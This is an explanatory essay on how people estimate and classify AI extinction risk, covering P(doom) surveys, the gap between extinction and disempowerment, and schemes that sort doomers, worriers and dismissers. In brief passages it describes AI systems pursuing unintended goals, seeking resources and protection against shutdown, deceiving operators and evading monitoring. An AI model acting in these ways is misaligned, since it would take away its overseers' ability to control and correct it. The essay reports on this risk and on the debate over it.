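# Levels of Belief in AI Extinction Risk: How They Are Classified, Why People Differ, and Whether Partial Concern Is Dismissal

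## What a level of concern about AI extinction consists of

Researchers, executives and the wider public disagree about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction. Some people put the chance near zero, some think extinction almost certain, and most fall somewhere between. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it. The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field (Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, 2026). The statement gives no probability, so it could be signed by someone who thinks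 the chance of extinction is one in a hundred or by someone who expects it to happen. Researchers' own estimates became a matter of public alarm in September 2026.

### The case for the risk and the case for doubt

The argument that AI could end humanity starts from capability. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and some are aiming for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Developers train such a system rather than writing its goals line by line, and training can leave it with goals that nobody intended. Researchers call the task of making a system pursue its makers' intended goals "alignment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two common ways of failing at it: developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or the system may draw the wrong lesson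 from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This hardly matters in a game, but it might in a system far more capable than its operators, because money, computing power and protection against shutdown help with almost any goal, and the system could pursue them at humanity's expense. It would not need malice to do so, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that, contrary to a common misconception, it would not need consciousness either. A perfectly obedient system could also do the damage if it were controlled by someone who wants to do harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an interview in which Hinton, speaking as a Nobel laureate, listed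 engineered pandemics and cyber attacks among his fears, as well as loss of control.

Doubters dispute different steps in this argument. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. Money would serve many of his own goals too, he writes, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Catastrophe requires systems so indifferent to everything else that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to gain power, and he finds that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems would be like this. He adds that many of the known cases of training gone wrong come from very simple systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash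 Kapoor, disputes an earlier step. They accept that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but they argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people can withhold it from a capable system. Engineers can already do this with audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a process when it passes a safety threshold, and the rule from computer security that a program gets access only to what its task requires. Companies would also have a commercial reason to use these controls, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying.

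Neither case is secure. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the thesis that control can keep people safe without alignment. Thorstad's criticism has a limited scope, because the failure of an argument for catastrophe is a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk, but bringing that estimate to zero takes a further argument. Such arguments are scarce in the academic literature. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found plenty of criticism in newspapers and opinion pages but hardly any scholarly work that develops the sceptical position systematically. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses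 a large existential risk or that it poses none. If she is right, the evidence is compatible with a wide range of intermediate views, and people who hold such views may still differ in several ways.

### Credence, worry and priority

Two people who both call themselves concerned about AI may fear different events. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, observes that some people fear extinction and are perhaps indifferent even to total unemployment, while others find moderate unemployment a realistic concern and extinction a fantasy. Grace thinks the two would probably arrive together. A person's level of concern therefore makes sense only in relation to a specific outcome, and it has three parts.

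A level of concern about AI extinction is a person's overall position on the risk, made up of credence, worry and priority. Credence is how likely the person thinks a claim is to be true, from 0 to 100%. Worry is how strongly they feel about the risk. Priority is the weight they give it in decisions, such as how to vote, what work to do or which policy to support.

A bet shows what a credence means. Someone who would pay at most £10 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow has a credence in rain of about 10%. A ticket on human extinction would be worthless because nobody would be left to collect, so the person who fears extinction instead takes money now and pays back a larger sum on an agreed date if humanity still exists. If that sum is £100 and interest is ignored, a person with a 10% credence in extinction by that date expects to pay back £90 on average, and so should accept any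 offer above £90 today. The threshold is £98 at a credence of 2% and £5 at 95%.

Such a bet reveals only a person's credence. Suppose Maria, a dentist, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at 10%. She lives as she did before, filling teeth, paying into her pension and voting on housing and schools. Tom, a software engineer, puts the chance at 2%, but he has left a well-paid job to work on making AI systems safer. Maria is five times as concerned as Tom if concern is measured by credence, but much less concerned if it is measured by priority.

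Tom and Maria may both be reasoning clearly. Tom may have calculated that a 2% chance of eight billion people dying amounts to 160 million deaths in expectation, and he has skills that bear on the problem. Maria may think that nothing a dentist does will shift the odds. Or she may never have asked how a 10% chance of everyone dying should change what she does, in which case her credence and her conduct don't fit together, and a friend could fairly tell her so. We can't tell which from her behaviour alone. Worry can vary independently of both credence and conduct. Maria might lie awake over her 10% while Tom thinks calmly about his 2%.

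In at least one audience, people's estimates of the probability of extinction also did not determine whether they thought the risk should be a priority. In March 2026 Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He and Kestin, the physicist who moderated the event, surveyed the audience before and after. They asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment was if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, and whether people agreed with the 2023 statement about global priority. Before the talk, 57% of the 89 people who completed both surveys put the probability at 40% or higher, and 93% agreed with the statement. At least 36% therefore put the probability below 40% but still wanted the world to treat the risk as a priority. These people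 chose to attend a talk about the book, so their opinions are a poor guide to anyone else's, and agreeing with a statement takes far less commitment than changing career.

Kestin and Soares also asked how confident people were in their own estimate. Confidence is separate from the estimate, since one person may say 10% after years of study and another may say it as a guess. Before the talk, only 17% of the audience called themselves very or completely confident. Kestin and Soares did not ask about worry, so a respondent who felt dread and one who felt nothing could have given identical answers.

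### Extinction, disempowerment and a good future

"Doom", the usual word for what people fear from AI, covers more than one outcome. Extinction is the plainest. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, with or without extinction. People might live on, even comfortably, in a world that AI systems run. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that includes extinction and any permanent loss of comparable gravity. *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) gives the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of it as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. P(doom), slang from AI circles, is the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe, though speakers differ over which outcomes they include and by what date.

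In a June 2025 forum post, *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov distinguishes extinction, disempowerment and what he calls eutopia, a future that is good for humanity. In a eutopia, humans who want to grow far beyond present human limits must have the resources and freedom to do so, with no fixed ceiling on how much they can matter in the long run. Those who prefer to remain ordinary biological humans must also have a reasonable share. If AI systems keep people healthy and entertained but let them rise only to ornamental roles, Nesov counts that as disempowerment.

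His follow-up, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, explains how such a world might come about. If AI systems ended up with even a slight regard for human welfare, they might keep humanity alive and well, because doing so would take only a tiny fraction of their resources. Nesov thinks this is a likely result of the present course of AI development. People might have everything they need day to day, but by his reckoning they would lose most of the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, and with them any chance of growing to match the systems in charge. A commenter on the post objected that the balance is fragile, because systems with slightly less regard for humans would find a better use for the same resources and humanity would die out.

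Whether this future is a kind of doom depends on what a person values. Nesov remarks that many people already feel both disempowered and content. They have no say in the direction of civilisation now, and a comfortable life managed by AI systems would seem to them much the same. Someone who cares about what humanity could become over millions of years, or who thinks that people ought to govern themselves, would see the same future as an irreversible catastrophe. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes a position in between, accepting that a future outside human control could turn out well but judging that achieving this looks extremely hard.

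Two people can agree on every forecast about AI and still report different values of P(doom). Suppose both expect a 10% chance of extinction, a 20% chance that humanity survives but loses control, and a 70% chance of a good future. If one counts only extinction as doom and the other also counts loss of control, their P(doom) values are 10% and 30%. They differ only in how they define doom, so new facts about AI would not resolve the difference.

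Published claims often don't make clear which outcome they are about. The Harvard survey, whose wording comes from an earlier survey of AI researchers, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so an answer of 50% doesn't show how likely the respondent thought extinction was. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 and gives extinction as an example. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80% in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025. In that interview "doom" meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, so his figure is not the probability that everybody dies. Duvenaud had in mind a gradual loss of control that could happen even if every AI system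 faithfully served the people operating it.

The ambiguity distorts arguments as well as numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, predicts extinction, and critics sometimes answer that AI systems would probably spare at least some people. Nesov replies that even if they did, much of Yudkowsky's reasoning would still support a prediction of disempowerment. Anyone who thinks disempowerment is about as bad as extinction will feel that the critics have missed the point. The ambiguity can also help people who fear extinction, when they defend only the broader and easier claim that AI poses an existential risk. A listener who would not mind living under AI management may accept that claim and still have no reason to expect anyone to die.

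Partial concern means believing that the risk is real but that the outcome is well short of certain. Dismissal means giving the risk no weight, either by treating its probability as zero or by granting that it exists but leaving it out of decisions. Tom, at 2%, is plainly not dismissing the risk. Maria's case is harder to judge, although her estimate is five times his. How should levels of concern be classified, why do people who can read the same arguments arrive at such different ones, and is partial concern a way of dismissing the risk?

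## What a stated probability of doom measures

The usual way to place someone on the scale from unconcerned to certain is to ask for their P(doom). In probability theory, P(A) means the probability of an event A. Regulars of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, began writing "P(doom)", partly as a joke, years before the wider public took an interest. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Interviewers began asking AI executives for their P(doom).

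### Estimates from 2023 and since

The blogger Scott Alexander collected some of the best-known estimates in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, dated 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4 came out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at 2% and the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3%. Alexander put the median machine learning researcher at 5 to 10%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 10 to 20%, and the average person working on alignment at about 30%. Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, said 35%. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 50% on what Alexander called a somewhat related question, and Yudkowsky seemed to be above 90%. Alexander's own estimate was about 33%, though he admitted to going back and forth more than he could justify. He warned that the list wrongly made everyone except Yudkowsky seem to be at or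 below 50%, and said he had trouble thinking of other famous pessimists who had published a specific number.

Two of the people on that list spoke out again in 2026, but neither gave a figure to replace his earlier one. Christiano said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. That sounds more worried than his earlier 10 to 20%, but it concerns a different outcome and a shorter period, so he may not have changed his mind. Yudkowsky rejects a percentage and says that if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

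Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. In October, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

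### Which outcome

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online chart of published estimates, identifies at least four questions that people answer when they give a P(doom): whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. One person's figures for these should rise roughly in that order, because each outcome includes most of the cases covered by the one before. Lining up different people's figures from lowest to highest, as Alexander did, may therefore compare answers to different questions.

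Extinction is the most demanding of the four. Soares told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he means literally everyone, down to the last human drawing the last breath. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out how much such a claim requires. A catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of extinction if anyone survived, so an AI system able to wreck the world's institutions would need some further means of reaching the survivors. Someone who finds it plausible that AI could help to start a terrible pandemic therefore has a reason to expect mass death, but needs another argument to get to extinction. (The same paper notes that extinction could also come without a collapse of civilisation beforehand.)

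News coverage has reported the same percentage for extinction and for a much smaller disaster, side by side. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) follows Hinton's 10% for extinction with a 10% estimate from more than 270 experts, published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The experts were estimating the chance of more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses within five years, if nobody introduces further safeguards. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of humanity, and a costly enough cyberattack could meet the definition without killing anyone.

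One person can have the same confusion. In September 2022 a LessWrong user called Aorou asked *Why Do AI Researchers Rate the Probability of Doom So Low?* Researchers were giving 5 to 10%, while Aorou thought humanity was probably doomed. Aorou's reasons included that almost any goal can go with high intelligence, that a misaligned machine is easier to build than an aligned one, and that a worldwide ban on AI research looked politically hopeless. Aorou, who describes a pounding heart and a mind that kept flinching away from the task, settled on 80%. Aorou later lowered the estimate to between 20 and 40% after separating human extinction from outcomes that were merely bad and unwelcome. The revision did not depend on any news about AI, and it meant that between half and three quarters of the original 80% had been for something other than extinction.

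### By when

Irving's sentence contains no date. This matters because a small risk adds up if people run it for long enough. Suppose the risk of extinction is q in any one year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − q, the chance of getting through 75 such years in a row is (1 − q)^75, and so the chance of extinction at some point in the 75 years is

1 − (1 − q)^75.

A constant yearly extinction risk of 0.1% gives a total risk of about 7% over 75 years, and a yearly risk of 1% gives about 53%. Adding up the 75 yearly risks of 1% would give 75%, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then.

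Globaia uses the formula in reverse to convert forecasts for 2100 into yearly rates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. AI experts gave 3%, or about 1 in 2,500 a year. Globaia puts society's tolerated risk of failure for an existing dam, which would be a local disaster, at 1 in 10,000 a year. The superforecasters' yearly risk of extinction is about half that, even though 0.38% by 2100 looks negligible.

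Hubinger's "more than 10%" over ten years implies a yearly risk of at least 1%. If that rate continued for 75 years, the total risk would be about 55%, so his claim is far more alarming than 10% by 2100. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his words correctly in the body, but the summary at the top changes the period to "this decade". With about four years of the decade left, 10% would require a yearly risk of about 2.6% rather than about 1%.

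These yearly figures are averages, but most people who fear superintelligence expect the danger to be concentrated in the years around its arrival and to shrink afterwards if humanity survives. Hubinger could think the risk is 10% over the next decade and almost nothing for the rest of the century, in which case he should reject the 55%. The conversion is useful for comparing two forecasts with different deadlines, but it doesn't show how either forecaster thinks the risk is spread over time.

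### On what condition

Some estimates assume that superintelligence exists, and others include the chance that nobody ever builds it. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance of extinction if superintelligence is built, and a 50% chance that it is built this century. Her probability of extinction from superintelligence built this century is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15%. She can truthfully answer "30%" or "15%", depending on whether the question assumes superintelligence is built. If she also thinks less capable AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity in the futures without superintelligence, that adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, for a total of 16%.

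People who agree about the danger can therefore report very different totals. If Ben shares Ana's 30% but is 90% sure that superintelligence is coming, his total for that route is 27%. If Carl also shares it but thinks the chance of superintelligence this century is only 10%, his total is 3%. Arguing about alignment would not settle their disagreement, which is only about how fast the technology will advance. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also a conditional claim, so someone could fully agree with the book and still have a modest P(doom) if they expected governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

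An estimate can also depend on an assumption about how the world responds. The Harvard audience, which had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, gave a median answer in the 40 to 60% band before the talk. AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023 without that assumption had a median of 5%. Most of this gap probably comes from who attended the talk, but Kestin and Soares accept that the assumption they added may have raised the answers.

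A forecast that doesn't assume a particular government response can mislead in the other direction. A comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* observes that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or curb the technology, so their optimism doesn't imply that governments need not act. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 20% without regulation and 2% with it, and is 90% confident that regulation will come. Her overall figure is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If a minister decided not to regulate because 3.8% seemed low, the risk by her estimate would be 20%.

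### What AI researchers answer

The figure that journalists quote most often for experts as a group comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that surveys researchers who have published at the main AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth edition of this survey and lists the three earlier ones, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

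In the 2022 edition, respondents' median probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. The median probability that this would happen because humans failed to control advanced AI was 10%, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome and so can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Different respondents answered the two questions, so the individuals were not necessarily inconsistent. People also tend to give round numbers, and when many answers are 5% and many are 10%, a small difference between two groups can move the median from one to the other.

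In 2023 the median answer to the general question was again 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. A version limited to the next hundred years had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that one wording again had a median of 10%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. For example, the answers 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 61% also have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The phrase "the average AI researcher" is therefore ambiguous, and a writer can use it for either 5% or 16%, depending on the point they want to make.

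The format of the question also mattered. For another item in the 2023 survey, respondents had to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a mean of 9% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". If anything, one would expect this figure to be higher than 16.2%, because the item assumed very advanced AI and because a future can be extremely bad without being as bad as extinction. Perhaps people give doom a smaller share when they must also assign probabilities to four other outcomes. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question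 was put.

AI Impacts ran the fourth edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, during the alarm over Coxon's resignation. The median probability given for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, as the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

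The median doubled in about a year, but this overstates how much more worried researchers became. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. In the pooled answers, the median would have been below 10% if two in every hundred respondents had written 5% instead of 10%. The rise may well be real, since the mean and the median moved in the same direction.

It is also unclear whom the figures represent. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. The survey does establish that concern about extinction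 or something comparable is common among people who publish AI research, but not that they agree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) finds that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 data ran from 0% to 70%.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They held that a government that restricts what people may build owes them a justification they can check, so they examined each possible basis for these probabilities. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of thousands of similar drivers, but there is no record of species that built superintelligence. A good enough theory could also yield a probability, as it does for the path of an asteroid, but nobody has such a theory of AI.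 Without records or a theory, a probability of extinction rests on the forecaster's own judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even an excellent record on ordinary questions tells us little about a forecaster's skill with very rare events. The arithmetic supports them. The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who says 1% about events whose real chance is one in a million will almost always receive a penalty of 0.01², or 0.0001, per question. That is too small to notice beside the scores on questions about elections and inflation, so a forecaster could exaggerate remote dangers ten-thousandfold for a whole career and still be rated superb.

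In a related objection, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of AI extinction give critics too little to test. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute Hubinger, who allows that survival may be up to 90% likely. The objection applies equally to low estimates, since survival would confirm an estimate of 0.1% no better than it would confirm Hubinger's. Parts of the argument for doom are easier to test, such as whether AI systems resist shutdown or deceive their operators.

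The surveys also support Narayanan and Kapoor. In the 2024 edition, researchers' median date for an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. Their median date for an even chance that every occupation can be automated was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, but changing the description moved the forecast by 56 years, so there is little reason to expect the same researchers' estimates of extinction risk to be exact.

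Critics of the 2024 essay said that it discussed influences that might push estimates of doom too high, but none that might push them too low. They also said that it set aside the possibility of reasoning directly about how AI systems work and what they might do, and that it went from claiming that the probability is unknown to claiming that it is small. The essay had advised governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One critic asked why those policies should not also have to be good enough if the risk were high.

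The critics' first complaint has merit. People who fear extinction are more likely to go into AI safety and to publish an estimate, which inflates the published figures. But Kestin and Soares note that career choices can also lower the estimates among AI researchers, since people who find the work too dangerous may avoid the field or leave it.

The last complaint is the most important. Knowing nothing about a risk gives us no more reason to think it low than to think it high. A government that waits for a reliable probability before acting will in the meantime behave as it would if the probability were low. Often it doesn't need a precise figure. Imagine a safety measure that would halve the risk of extinction but whose downsides were as bad as the loss of a million lives. With eight billion people alive, it would be worth adopting if the risk were above 1 in 4,000. The government could be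 confident that the risk was above or below that line while being very unsure of the exact figure. Another comment on Hanania's article makes a similar point, that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the chance by a few orders of magnitude.

That works for measures with little downside. A decades-long halt to AI research, however, might cause millions of deaths by delaying cures, so it could be justified if the probability of doom is 30% but not if it is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still applies here, because the decision depends on a probability that nobody can estimate with confidence.

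### A point or a range

A range may be more honest when a single figure would suggest too much precision. Christiano gives 10 to 20% and Aorou gives 20 to 40%, and someone who can't choose between 5% and 25% can say "5 to 25%". But it is hard to say what such a range measures, because extinction from AI will either happen or not, and there are no repeated trials whose true frequency could lie within the range. A range is most usefully read as a forecast of the person's own future opinion. Someone who says "5 to 25%" then expects that, after a year of studying the question, their estimate would probably fall between those figures.

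A range understood in this way shows how far someone thinks their estimate might move, which a single number does not. Suppose two advisers both say 10%, but one would be surprised if her estimate ever left the range of 8 to 12%, while the other could imagine ending up at 1% or 40%. They should accept the same terms for a single bet on human survival. But the second adviser has much more to gain from further research, and should change her mind more readily in response to new evidence.

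In an example from Kauk's study, the respondents were 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. He asked each the general question from the AI Impacts survey and requested a best estimate with a 90% interval around it. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Making a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, but the upper end of the interval was on average 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium one. Point estimates alone would not have shown this difference. The agreement around 10% is not evidence that 10% is correct, because the models learned from human writing, including published surveys. Kauk warns that chatbots may convey a consensus about AI risk that doesn't exist among humans.

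Ranges can also mislead. A range from 1 to 90% would be compatible with almost any behaviour. Preset bands can be worse, because the survey's designer chooses the cutoffs. In the Harvard survey, the lowest band was "under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible", so a person who thought extinction impossible and a person who put it at 4% would have ticked the same box. Policymakers also have to replace a range with a single figure or a rule at some point, since a government either adopts a measure or does not.

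It is better to give both a best estimate and a range for a definite claim. An example is "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills every human being by 2050 if no treaty limits its development, and I could see myself moving to anywhere between 3% and 25%." This is too long for a headline, but it lets another person disagree with a particular part, and its author can later tell whether a new number reflects a changed opinion or a different claim.

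## Doomers, worriers, dismissers and other classifications

In conversation, people call someone a doomer or a sceptic but rarely specify an outcome, a deadline and a condition. Several writers have tried to classify opinion about AI risk more carefully, but they use different criteria: how probable doom is, how hard AI will be to control, what AI will do to the world, or which danger deserves attention first. The same person can therefore be grouped with quite different people depending on the scheme.

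### Sorting by probability

In *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Aryeh Englander divides experts into doomers, worriers and dismissers. He calls the scheme very oversimplified but useful.

His doomers think humanity is almost certainly doomed, and they often put the probability above 95% or even 99%. He names Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture. He says their confidence often comes from a theory that intelligence has a core ingredient, or "secret sauce", that humans have and chimpanzees lack. On this theory, an AI system either has the ingredient or doesn't. Once developers find it, perhaps by accident, the system soon far surpasses people because it runs at digital speed, copies itself and can read the whole internet. Current alignment methods would then fail, since they work only on systems without the ingredient.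 Anyone who believes this will want to stop research that might produce such a system until somebody has solved alignment.

A reader objected that Leahy worries for the opposite reason. Leahy thinks developers have no secret ingredient left to find and need only more data and computing power. Englander accepted the correction and added extremely short timelines as a second reason for being a doomer. So two people can be equally sure of doom but disagree about what intelligence is.

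Worriers see many ways in which advanced AI might lead to catastrophe, from the breakdown of democracy to a deliberate takeover by misaligned systems. They may find the doomers' account plausible without being confident in it. Their estimates of the risk run from less than 0.1% to more than 90%, and Englander guesses that most people who work on AI safety or policy are worriers. People in the field also disagree about more than the size of the risk. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them opposed the standard views than the interviewer had expected, and the field seemed more split than an outsider might suppose.

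Dismissers hold that the risk should play no part in policy, and Englander gives five reasons why someone might think so:

- Dangerous AI is very far away.
- It will arrive so gradually that society will have plenty of time to adjust.
- Alignment will be so easy that developers will solve it anyway. Englander puts Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, here.
- There may be a big problem, but every proposed remedy is worse.
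- A takeover by AI, even one that kills everybody, would not be so bad, because it is the natural evolution of intelligence.

Englander thinks many dismissers object mainly to the remedies. He includes people who oppose government intervention on principle and people who say that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. The label suits someone who would reject regulation however great the danger. It fits less well when someone judges a particular ban to be worse than the deaths it might prevent, because that person has given the risk some weight.

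"Doomer" on its own is even less definite. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, a page on the educational website AISafety.info, distinguishes three views that can get someone called a doomer. The broadest is that extinction is plausible enough to justify trade-offs to prevent it. A stronger view, held by Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to avoid. The fatalistic view is that extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. People use "doomer" this way in arguments about climate change, but few who fear AI are fatalists. In the broadest sense, Tom, the engineer who changed career over a 2% risk, is a doomer, while Maria, who puts the risk at 10% but gives up nothing to prevent it, may not be.

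The same page lists neutral names from Rob Bensinger, who also works at the institute. People whose P(doom) is below 2% are "AGI risk fractionalists", those from about 2 to 20% are "AGI-wary", those from about 20 to 80% are "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% are "AGI-grim". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) Bensinger has separate terms for people's views on whether and when to build AGI. But P(doom) is ambiguous, so two people who agree on every forecast can still fall into different bands if only one of them counts disempowerment as doom. And if Tom lowered his estimate from 2% to 1.9%, he would move into the same band as people who think extinction is impossible.

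### Sorting by how hard AI is to control

The Simon Fraser University chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* accompanies a forthcoming book by risk scholar William Leiss and Richard Smith, who teaches communication at the university. They group estimates by the reasoning behind them, particularly the reasoning about whether people can control AI from outside. The four positions are "tractable" (external control suffices), "serious" (the problem is solvable with effort), "severe" (external control is inadequate) and "near-certain" (alignment is unsolvable).

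External control means monitoring, constraining and overseeing a system. *About the Book* contrasts it with self-control, which means building values into the system so that it behaves safely because of those values rather than because safe behaviour happens to benefit it. Leiss and Smith think that nearly all existing policy relies on external control alone, and that AI systems are getting steadily better at evading it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who trust audits, monitoring and circuit breakers, would presumably be classified as "tractable".

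Grouping people by their reasons helps explain why two people who give the same probability of extinction can disagree about so much else. But the four positions don't form a single scale, because "serious" (solvable with effort) is about the amount of work needed, while "severe" (external control is inadequate) is about which method will fail. A researcher may well think that external control is hopeless but that developers could, with effort, build in good values, which would place her in both groups.

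The grouping also leaves out whether anyone will build the dangerous system. Ana and Carl disagree only about how likely superintelligence is to arrive this century, so they would share a position on the chart, even though her total is 15% and his is 3%.

Leiss and Smith campaign for a halt to advanced AI as well as classifying people's views on its risks. The description of their book, *Treacherous Tech*, due in spring 2027, calls for an indefinite global pause on the most advanced AI under the slogan "Stop AI!" It also says that no benefit, however great, could justify even the remotest chance of human extinction. If so, the four positions make no difference to policy, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks the problem tractable should want the same pause as someone who puts it at 99%. Their chart marks a conflict of interest beside people who lead or co-founded companies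 building frontier AI, with a note that this is not an accusation of dishonesty. It has no such mark for people whose books or organisations depend on the danger being great.

### Sorting by what AI will do to the world

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, classifies predictions by two outcomes, whether developers will build superintelligence powerful enough to overturn the economic and military order and whether they will be able to control it.

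People who expect both superintelligence and human control over it hold a view called the dominance doctrine. They expect that once AI can do AI research, the leading country or company will improve its systems faster than its rivals, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader could then develop weapons and cyberattacks that disable its opponents' defences with little loss to itself, and nobody could catch up. People who expect superintelligence but not control hold the extinction doctrine. They often agree that there will be a race, and add that racing makes developers cut corners on safety.

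People who expect neither outcome hold the replacement doctrine. They think AI will take over some or most of people's current tasks, but that separate states and a recognisable economy will continue. This is the loosest of the three groups. It includes people who expect more jobs than before and people who expect almost none, so someone who fears AI will ruin most workers is in the same group as someone who expects general prosperity.

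Unlike Englander's, the scheme has a place for people who believe that superintelligence is only years away and worry mainly that China will build it first. They might agree with believers in the extinction doctrine about almost everything to do with the technology and still recommend racing to build it rather than halting development.

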